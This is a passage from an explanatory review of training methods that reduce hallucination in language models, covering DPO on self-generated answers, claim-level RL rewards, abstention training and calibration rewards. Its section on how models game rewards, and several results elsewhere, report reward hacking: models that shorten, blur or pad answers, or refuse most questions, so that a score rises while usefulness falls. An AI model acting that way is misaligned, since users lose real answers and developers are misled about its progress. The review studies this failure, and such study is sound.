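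Qwen2 gave no right answers to about 30% of the 24,000 training questions and only right answers to 22%. The other 11,485 questions produced 85,041 pairs. Leaving out questions that the model never gets right is useful because fine-tuning on facts it doesn't know can increase hallucination, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

However, one right answer in eight is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a lucky guess is improbable because an open question has so many possible answers. That is reasonable when the answer is a full name, but less so when it is a date. Suppose a model knows only that the first microwave amplifier dates from the 1950s and picks a year from that decade at random each time. Each guess has a 10% chance of being right, so the chance of at least one right answer in eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

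The limit of eight pairs gives these lucky guesses more influence. One right answer and seven wrong ones make seven pairs, while four of each make 16, which the limit cuts to eight. A question the model may have guessed correctly once therefore counts almost as much as one it answers correctly half the time. Requiring two or three right answers would exclude many of the guesses, though also some facts that the model knows but rarely produces.

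### The DPO loss

DPO adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(R) − log(W)])

- **R** is the probability that the model now gives to the right answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. A value of 2 means that the answer has become twice as likely.
- **W** is the same ratio for the wrong answer.
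- **log(R) − log(W)** measures how far training has moved the model towards the right answer relative to the wrong one.
- **β** (beta) scales this difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1. A smaller value allows the model to move further from the original before the loss levels off.
- **σ** (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
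- **−log** makes the loss large when that result is near 0 and small when it is near 1.

Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs while the original model stays fixed. Dividing by the original model's probabilities avoids penalising long answers merely because all long texts have low probabilities.

The table gives the loss after four possible changes, with β at 0.1.

| Right answer becomes | Wrong answer becomes | Loss |
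|---|---|---|
| no more or less likely | no more or less likely | 0.693 |
| twice as likely | half as likely | 0.626 |
| half as likely | one-eighth as likely | 0.626 |
| half as likely | twice as likely | 0.765 |

The first row is the starting point, and the second is the intended result. The third has the same loss as the second, even though the right answer has become less likely. This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on how likely the right answer is relative to the wrong one. If both become less likely, other outputs must become more likely, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

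Ordinary fine-tuning on right answers avoids this problem because it directly makes those answers more likely, but it gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Fine-tuning Baichuan1 on its own right answers raised its accuracy on FactualBench from 48.2% to 51.3%, while DPO on all the available pairs raised it to 58.3%. Adding fine-tuning to DPO, either beforehand or at the same time, gave smaller gains than DPO alone.

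### Results on seven tests

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on pairs from 24,000 questions. They trained Baichuan1 twice, once on the same number and once on the full training set. The table shows the results for Qwen2 and for Baichuan1 trained on the full set.

| Test | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|
| FactualBench: short factual questions | 56.3% → 58.8% | 48.2% → 58.3% |
| TruthfulQA: popular misconceptions | 52.8% → 54.5% | 30.2% → 35.9% |
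| HalluQA: misleading questions in Chinese | 46.4% → 49.8% | 32.0% → 38.9% |
| CMMLU: Chinese multiple-choice questions | 80.9% → 82.2% | 48.9% → 50.9% |
| HaluEval: whether an answer contains a hallucination | 52.3% → 54.0% | 50.4% → 52.1% |
| AlignBench: general skills in Chinese, out of 10 | 6.69 → 6.96 | 5.03 → 5.38 |
| AlpacaEval: share of replies preferred to the original model's | 58.3% | 64.0% |

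Every score improved, including those for writing, mathematics and role play within AlignBench. Some of the gains are small. Qwen2 answered 15 more of the 450 HalluQA questions correctly, and 14 more of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. HaluEval asks for a yes or no, so scores of 52–54% are barely better than chance. The consistent improvement across benchmarks is more convincing than any of these gains alone.

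Most of Baichuan1's gain on FactualBench came from the first 24,000 questions, which raised its score to 57.4%. Using more than seven times as many questions added less than one percentage point.

The researchers also trained both models with three earlier methods: the 2024 self-evaluation method described above, and FLAME and FactTune, which check long answers against outside sources. On Qwen2, all three slightly lowered accuracy on FactualBench but did better on other tests. Self-evaluation raised Qwen2's TruthfulQA score to 58.0%, higher than self-memory alignment did, though self-evaluation's training had included some TruthfulQA questions. The grader preferred FLAME's replies to the original model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for self-memory alignment's.

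In the results reported by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, their method improved the average score about nine times as much as the best rival on Qwen2 and four times as much on Baichuan1. Their summary of the comparison swaps the two figures. The average covers every test except AlpacaEval.

| Change in average score | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-memory alignment, 24,000 questions | +2.22 | +3.90 |
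| Best rival | +0.24 | +0.95 |
| Ratio | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| Ratio without FactualBench | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The ratio for Qwen2 is large mainly because the best rival gained almost nothing. If the rival had gained 0.1 points, the ratio would have been 22, with the same gain from self-memory alignment. The average also includes FactualBench, whose training questions only self-memory alignment used. Without FactualBench, self-memory alignment still comes first, but by a factor of about three. The difference in points, about two on Qwen2 and three on Baichuan1, describes the advantage better than either ratio.

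The first version of the paper covered only these two models, both good at Chinese. A later version adds Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on FactualBench rose from 56.0% to 58.5%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 33.9% to 43.0%. Part of Llama's improvement may be better use of Chinese, since it is stronger in English than in Chinese and its scores rose by an average of 5.8 points on the four Chinese tests (with AlignBench converted to a scale of 100), compared with 1.4 on the two English ones, TruthfulQA and HaluEval. All four models are small by current standards. The researchers list Baichuan1 as a closed model, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment with the largest data set.

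Two methods that need no retraining were also tested on Llama. DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers of the model, improved the average by 0.3 points. ITI, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with true answers, improved scores on both tests with misleading questions but lowered the average by 6.8 points.

One of the smallest gains was on SimpleQA, where Qwen2's accuracy rose from 3.4% to 3.8%, or about 16 more right answers out of 4,326. A change that small could be chance. It is also roughly what one would expect from a method that improves recall, because a model this small probably hasn't learned most of the facts in the test.

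On biographies, Qwen2's FActScore rose from 50.8% to 53.4%, while the three rival methods raised it to between 55.8% and 57.1%. Those methods had trained the model on biographies, and FActScore can rise when a model writes less, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the model became better at recalling facts. But they suggest that a developer who wants accurate long texts shouldn't rely on short questions alone.

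### Why copied answers do worse

Training a model directly on correct reference answers might be simpler than waiting for it to produce its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried this with Baichuan1, using both DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. They also had the model write answers with the encyclopedia description included in its prompt, which made the answers nearly always correct. The average change in the table again excludes AlpacaEval.

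| Training on Baichuan1 | FactualBench | Multiple choice (CMMLU) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 48.9% | – |
| DPO: own right answers over own wrong ones | 58.3% | 50.9% | +5.0 |
| DPO: GPT-4's right answers over GPT-4's wrong ones | 49.1% | 50.7% | −1.4 |
| DPO: answers written with the description over own wrong ones | 18.2% | 48.1% | −13.7 |
| DPO: GPT-4's right answers over own wrong ones | 5.4% | 46.9% | −21.6 |
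| Fine-tuning: own right answers | 51.3% | 48.8% | +1.3 |
| Fine-tuning: answers written with the description | 55.6% | 51.4% | −5.7 |
| Fine-tuning: GPT-4's right answers | 55.9% | 49.6% | −10.2 |

The worst result, 5.4%, came from training the model to prefer GPT-4's answers to its own wrong ones. GPT-4's answers are short, while the model's are often longer, so the model can tell them apart by style without learning anything about which are true. It can then reduce the DPO loss by making its normal way of writing less likely, even if GPT-4's answers don't become more likely. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that training improves the score without achieving its purpose.

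The multiple-choice results support this explanation, since accuracy fell by only two points on those questions but by 43 on written answers. If training had erased the model's knowledge, the multiple-choice score would probably have fallen much further. Training seems instead to have damaged the model's ability to write an answer.

The same problem arose even when the model wrote the correct answers in its own words, if it could see the description while writing them. It wrote the wrong answers without the description, so the two answers in each pair again differed in more than whether they were true. When GPT-4 wrote both answers, there was no such difference for the model to learn, and its accuracy changed little.

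Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers taught Baichuan1 to answer short questions but made it much worse at other tasks. Its HaluEval score fell from 50% to 12%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in its average score. Guessing yes or no would get about half the questions right, and the software marks any reply it can't parse as wrong, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Copying short answers had apparently taught it a style unsuited to other tasks.

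Wan, Huang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, point to a different problem with copied answers: they may contain facts the model doesn't know. Their method checks for this mismatch and tries to reduce it before training. Both problems could occur together, but missing knowledge wouldn't explain why the order of damage in Baichuan1 follows the differences in style so closely.

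A model can also become more accurate by training on another model's answers. Qwen2 reached 58.2% on FactualBench after DPO on Baichuan1's right and wrong answers, nearly matching the 58.8% it reached with its own. But after training on Baichuan1's answers, the grader preferred Qwen2's replies to the original model's only 39% of the time, compared with 58% after training on its own. In this comparison, the main advantage of self-generated answers is that they preserve the model's other abilities. Factual accuracy depends more on the right and wrong answers coming from the same source than on whether that source is the model itself.

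### What the reference answers add

Self-memory alignment trains a model on its own sentences, but the choice between them depends on an encyclopedia and on GPT-4, so this choice can teach the model new facts. For example, if a model guesses ten different years for an event and training favours the right one, the model has learned the year from the reference answer.

Learning individual facts in this way can't easily explain the test results, because the test questions come from different encyclopedia entries from the training questions. A few facts may appear in more than one entry, but training must also have changed something more general. The researchers believe the model makes better use of its memory. After DPO, Baichuan1's internal representations were also more similar to those of Qwen2-72B, a much larger model. That fits their explanation, but many kinds of improvement could produce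 the same similarity.

Training might also have taught the models to write more carefully. At high temperature, Qwen2's wrong answers could be long and muddled. When asked for the English name of a race in the game *World of Warcraft*, it once replied "Ogres" and then added several names it had made up. Training against such answers could improve scores on many tests without making any particular fact easier to recall. A useful control would be to train on pairs of clear and muddled answers, regardless of whether they were true. If accuracy rose just as much, better recall would be an unlikely explanation for the original gains.

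Another weakness of the grading is that it counts "I don't know" as wrong. If a model declines seven times and makes one lucky guess, all seven pairs train it to guess. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a model should know such popular facts. Only about 1% of answers on the test were evasive, so the rule probably made little difference to their scores. It could do much more harm to a model that often abstains, such as GPT-5-mini. Leaving abstentions out of the pairs would remove the pressure to guess, though it wouldn't teach the model when to abstain.

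The method also doesn't address faithfulness errors, because every training question has to be answered from the model's memory. A model trained to rely more on its memory might give less weight to a document that contradicts it. Testing this would require questions whose prompts include a fact that conflicts with the model's memory.

Later work has changed both the preference pairs and the form of training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) deals with pairs in which the preferred answer is false, for instance because a human rater liked its confident tone. Its method, F-DPO, uses true-or-false labels to swap the answers in these pairs before training. Self-memory alignment avoids this error if the reference and the grader are right, because it chooses the preferred answer for its accuracy.

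*KnowRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that reason before they answer. It reports that the rate of incorrect answers on SimpleQA fell by 20.3%, while the models remained strong on difficult science and mathematics questions. This rate is a different measure from the accuracy that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report, and a model can lower it just by abstaining more.

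## Training a model on its own answers checked against outside sources

Self-memory alignment compares each short answer with a reference answer, but biographies and explanations have no reference answer. For longer answers, researchers use software to check each claim against Wikipedia or web pages, then train the model on the results. This external memory is needed only during training, since the model afterwards answers from its weights.

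### FactTune and FLAME

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes FactTune, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one for truth. Every two answers with different scores form a preference pair, so ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs. The model then trains on the pairs with DPO.

One version of FactTune uses FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source. The other needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a small Llama model answers it 20 times. Software groups the answers that mean the same, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. This measures consistency, so a misconception that the model always repeats would get the highest possible score.

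Tian and colleagues trained FactTune on questions about 296 people and 150 medical conditions and tested it on questions about others. Compared with the Llama 2 chat model of the same size (7 billion parameters), FactTune cut the share of false claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers. Only the version trained on answers checked against Wikipedia gave both more correct statements and fewer false ones on both tasks, though the version that used no outside source came close.

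*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) begins with a pilot study on biographies, which tested whether a model could learn from better answers written with retrieved text in the prompt.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| No further training, retrieved text in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
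| Fine-tuning on the answers written with retrieved text | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO: its own better answers over its own worse ones | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO: answers written with retrieved text over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The last row has the worst result, even though the preferred answers were the most accurate. Lin and colleagues think this happened because those answers contained facts the model didn't know, as in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. The pairs may also have differed in style, as they did when Baichuan1 trained on copied answers. The pilot can't separate the two explanations.

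FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers to instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and on human answers to the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The model itself first sorts the instructions into these two groups. In the DPO stage, one score measures how well an answer follows the instruction and another measures the share of its claims that retrieved text supports.

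With Llama 2 70B, FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than standard training. It seemed no less helpful, since a GPT-4 grader preferred its replies 51.2% of the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) lists the published score after each stage. FLAME's advantage came mainly from the fine-tuning stage, after which it scored 49.5% and standard training scored 44.7%. The DPO stage then lowered FLAME's score to 47.9% and standard training's slightly more, to 42.3%.

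### RLFH step by step

A preference pair compares whole answers, so DPO can make a true claim less likely just because it appears in the rejected answer. FactTune and FLAME also collect their pairs before DPO begins, and the changing model may no longer make the same mistakes. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), repeats these steps throughout training:

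1. The current model answers a question.
2. The same model splits the answer into sentences and each sentence into atomic claims.
3. Software retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim. The model reads them and labels the claim correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter.
4. The model rates how informative each claim is, from 1 (minor detail) to 5 (crucial).
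5. Two formulas turn the labels and ratings into rewards, and software attaches these to particular tokens, the chunks of text that the model produces.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights so that tokens with high rewards become more likely.

The rewards are:

truth reward for a claim = α × f(truth label) × |g(informativeness)|

information reward for a sentence = β × log(μ + max(ε, sum of g(informativeness) over its claims))

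The function f is positive for correct claims and negative for wrong or vague ones, and g converts the rating into points. Multiplying f by g penalizes an error about something important more than an error about a detail. The logarithm gives each further claim in a sentence a smaller bonus, while μ and ε set the penalty for an uninformative sentence. The weights α and β set the relative importance of truth and information.

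Each truth reward goes to the last token of its claim. If the model writes "Alan Turing was born in 1911 and worked at Bletchley Park", the penalty for the wrong year falls on "1911" and the reward for the true claim falls on "Park". A single reward for the whole sentence would combine the penalty and the reward.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require several facts. They tested the models on 256 other HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from the reading test SQuADv2 and the FActScore biographies.

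| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, HotpotQA | 65.2% → 71.4% | 63.4% → 65.1% |
| FActScore, SQuADv2 | 77.7% → 78.6% | 81.3% → 83.0% |
| FActScore, biographies | 48.7% → 55.8% | 46.7% → 52.3% |
| Correct claims per biography | 17.6 → 17.3 | 20.9 → 17.5 |
| Wrong claims per biography | 12.5 → 11.0 | 23.1 → 15.5 |
| Biography prompts answered | 84% → 79% | 73% → 59% |

Llama's improvement on HotpotQA is the most convincing, because the model made more correct claims per answer (6.2 instead of 4.6) and fewer wrong ones. Qwen's higher score on biographies came with shorter answers and many more refusals, which FActScore leaves out.

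Rewarding individual claims raised Llama's average FActScore over the three tests from 63.9% to 68.6%, while giving one reward for each whole answer raised it only to 64.7%. Having the model judge itself as it trained mattered less. With a frozen copy as the judge, Llama still reached 67.5%, and Qwen did just as well as when it judged itself. Wen and colleagues warn that a model acting as its own judge could approve its own errors. Their main experiments cover only factual answers, so they don't show how the training affects skills such as mathematics.

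### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

Models that reason at length before answering can be less accurate when they write long factual answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reported that evidence supported 44.7% of the claims from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The researchers, mostly at Meta, suspected that training for reasoning had concentrated on mathematics and programming, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts.

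Their reward for an answer with T claims, of which F have support, is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The three terms measure precision, detail and relevance. To measure relevance, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets a score of −1.

In the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The claim checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence with Google Search. Because every answer needs checking during training, Meta cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds.

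The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO, pairs chosen for precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
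| GRPO, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Meta's main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0. Its precision is almost the same as the DPO model's, but GPT-4o preferred its replies far more often, by 16.6 points. Most of that difference comes from the relevance term, since GRPO without it leads DPO by only 5.7 points. The preference score is the only check on helpfulness, and it covers the same kinds of factual prompts.

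### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the score for each claim with a single verdict:

reward = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, otherwise 0

They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. For each prompt, they saved up to ten web pages in advance. During training, software picks the most relevant passages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer at once. This takes a quarter to half as long as VeriScore. Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities (a KL penalty), which discourages changes that don't raise the reward.

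The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong. For short answers, it is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Hallucination rate, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
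| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims the model dropped were false. On PopQA, its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. This is a drop of 44.4 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms, though the paper's abstract describes it as 44.4% fewer. The model declined to answer over half of the questions and gave about two fewer right answers per 100 questions. When it had to answer everything, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

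The skill tests cover mathematics, programming and following instructions, so they are a broader check than Meta's. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same tests to decide when to stop training, so the scores aren't independent evidence that the model keeps its skills. The VeriScore model's poor chat score may also reflect a weaker version of that reward, which seems to lack Meta's relevance term. Meta's own model also did worse with the grader when trained without that term.

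### Why the two rewards push differently

Suppose a model gives four answers to one prompt and the checker makes no mistakes. The table compares Meta's precision term with the all-or-nothing reward. The brackets show each value's difference from the group's average, and GRPO uses this difference to strengthen or weaken an answer.

| Answer | Precision term | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 true claims, none false | 0.90 (+0.36) | 1 (+0.5) |
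| 9 true claims, 1 false | 0.82 (+0.28) | 0 (−0.5) |
| 5 true claims, 5 false | 0.45 (−0.09) | 0 (−0.5) |
| "I don't know" | 0 (−0.54) | 1 (+0.5) |

The precision term makes the answer with one error more likely because its score is still above average. The all-or-nothing reward makes both that answer and the half-false one less likely, and gives "I don't know" the same score as an answer made up of nine true claims. If all four answers contained an error, they would all get 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

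The rewards also affect length differently. Suppose that each claim has an independent 80% chance of being true:

| Number of claims | Average precision term | Average all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The precision term favours longer answers even when λ is 0, because the 1 added to the denominator matters less as the number of claims grows. The all-or-nothing reward favours the shortest possible answer, so the KL penalty has to keep the model from producing almost empty answers.

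Other designs keep claim-by-claim checking but apply it more narrowly. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct facts in a preferred answer and the incorrect ones in a rejected answer. *BALTO* (2026) penalises only the tokens that make a claim false. If a model writes that revenue fell by 11.4% and only the figure is wrong, the penalty applies only to the figure. For models that reason before answering, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for a correct final answer.

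### How models game the rewards

Training can raise a reward without making the model more useful, most easily by teaching the model to write less. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with a version of FactTune, its FActScore on biographies rose from 48.7% to 54.1%, but the average number of correct claims per biography fell from 17.6 to 5.7. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their model also gave brief, uninformative replies when the KL penalty was too weak, and that tripling the penalty prevented this.

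A model can also make its claims vaguer. "She made important contributions to chemistry" is much harder to get wrong than the name and date of a discovery. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training with VeriScore led to general statements like this.

Rewarding detail discourages short answers but encourages padding with true, irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of Meta's model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The model rewarded for precision and detail showed the same effect on a larger scale. It had the highest precision of all and made many more supported claims than the original, yet GPT-4o preferred its replies only 36.9% of the time.

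Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of the biographies from their own, much shorter run of Meta's method, at the low end of the 36–46% range across the methods that produce long answers. The reward does give credit for filler, but this comparison doesn't show that the reward made filler more common.

If a reward gives credit for refusing, a model may refuse nearly everything. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher on average whenever p is below two-thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but it declined 93% of the questions and its right answers fell from nine to two.

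A model rewarded for staying close to supplied documents can earn the reward by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defences against this only move the problem elsewhere.

Most defences add another term to the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts, rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that simply adding a hallucination penalty to the reward for the medical task encourages the model to game the reward. Its method weights the penalty by how well the answer does the task. Each added term needs its own judge, which a model may also learn to exploit.

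### When the source is silent or wrong

Sources often neither confirm nor contradict a claim. FactTune's Wikipedia version and Meta's reward treat such a claim as unsupported, and RLFH penalises it as vague, so all three discourage true facts that the source omits. The all-or-nothing reward lets the claim pass, so an invention that no retrieved page mentions isn't penalised. This loophole doesn't seem to have ruined the results, since the test afterwards counted unsupported claims as wrong and their share still fell.

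Amatya and colleagues found that passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Separately, two of the researchers judged the evidence for 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore's verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many of the penalties in training may therefore fall on claims that the evidence supports.

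Every method here rewards agreement with the source, so a source that is wrong does more harm than one that lacks the relevant information. If the retrieved pages repeat a myth, a model that states the truth gets a lower score. If one bad page contradicts one of ten true claims, Meta's precision term falls from 0.91 to 0.82, while the all-or-nothing reward drops from 1 to 0. Scattered mistakes like this mostly add noise, but an error shared by many pages would teach the model a falsehood. *FARCA* (2026) tries to limit the damage by giving less weight to unreliable checks, though this requires knowing which checks are unreliable.

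### The 2026 retest

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, Meta's method, KnowRL and two others, but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME beat standard training on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. A grader preferred FLAME's replies 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, which casts doubt on the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. The researchers had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and retired grader, which may explain part of the difference.

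They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and tested it on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. No method improved the results substantially. Meta's method had the largest credible gain, raising a combined measure of precision and recall on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 after irrelevant claims were removed.

The retest is weak evidence against Meta's method because it used about a tenth of the published training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The tests also differed. Before this training, the same Llama model had a precision of 25.9% on biographies in Meta's evaluation and 35.8% in the retest, a difference about half as large as the gain Meta reported.

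The retest also suggests that training a model to write accurate long answers can make it guess more on short questions, a side effect that Meta's six tests of long answers couldn't reveal. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the original Llama declined 81% and answered 15% wrongly. After Meta's training, it declined 41% and answered 53% wrongly, while its right answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Almost all of this change was present after the preliminary fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began.

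Amatya and colleagues didn't retest FactTune, RLFH or the all-or-nothing reward. Wen and colleagues ran FactTune with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, which raised the average FActScore only from 63.9% to 64.5%. Tian and colleagues reported a much larger gain on older models, but the tests and training questions were also different.

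## Training a model to say it does not know

The training methods in the last two sections help a model produce facts it has stored. They can't help with a birthday that never appeared in the model's training text, because it could only get the date right by luck. Abstention training takes the questions that self-memory alignment skipped because the model never answered them correctly, and uses them to teach the model when to say it does not know.

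### Refusals as training examples

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early method for training a model to say it does not know. Developers find the training questions that the model answers incorrectly, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to those questions and to answer the others. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method this way and applied it to models with retrieved text.

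In tests on LLaMA-style models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, those trained with R-Tuning were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than those trained to answer everything. The original pretrained models also did well on those questions, which suggests that R-Tuning taught the models which questions to attempt rather than new facts.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) retested the method on newer models in *TruthRL*, a study mostly from Meta. They classed a question as unknown only if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts. Without retrieved text, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53 to 34 per 100 questions, but its right answers also fell, from 32 to 20. Both before and after training, it was right on about 37% of the questions it attempted, so its choice of which questions to decline was no better than random. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on attempted questions rose from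 27% to 46%, but its number of right answers fell by more than half.

### A reward of 1, 0 or −1

TruthRL itself uses reinforcement learning and builds a one-point penalty for errors into the reward. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so answering pays only when p is above 0.5. For any other three rewards, answering pays when:

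p > (abstention reward − wrong reward) ÷ (right reward − wrong reward)

A model can learn to abstain without stating its confidence. TruthRL trains with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose one of eight answers is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions, which score 0, are above average and become more likely. With five right answers and one wrong, the average is 0.5 and the abstentions become less likely. By Wei and colleagues' own formula, a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe any group containing a right answer as doing so.

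They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the four sets. The models abstained on the rest.

| Right / wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | Llama 3.1 8B, documents | Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | Qwen2.5-7B, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
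| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| Reward of 1 or −1, no credit for abstaining | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

Compared with the untrained models, models trained with TruthRL gave 32 to 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and at most four fewer right ones. Llama, when given documents, gave about seven more right answers. The comparison with the 1 or −1 reward is fairer, because it separates the effect of rewarding abstention from the effect of the extra training. In that comparison, models trained with TruthRL gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

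The benefits of TruthRL also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it raised the share of right answers from 83.0% to 84.6% and cut the share of wrong ones from 16.3% to 12.7%. R-Tuning made the model decline 91.3% of the problems and lowered its share of right answers to 2.4%, even though the model could solve most of the problems before this training.

The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. When the models were given documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 35 per 100 questions for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only about eight for Llama 3.3 70B, which made far fewer errors to begin with.

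### Rewarding honest confidence

TruthRL fixes the confidence threshold during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer together with its confidence, and leave the decision about what to do with it to the user. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses this formula:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

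p × (2q − q²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most, p², by stating the true probability. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.64 with a stated confidence of 80%, 0.60 with 100% and 0.55 with 50%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first c in the formula, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0, than by giving an honest 80% answer, which would earn −0.16 on average. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, would cause the same problem even with c in the formula. An honest 50% answer would then earn about −0.19 on average, still less than the absurd one. The squared error avoids this because it never exceeds 1,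 so the point for a right answer always offsets it.

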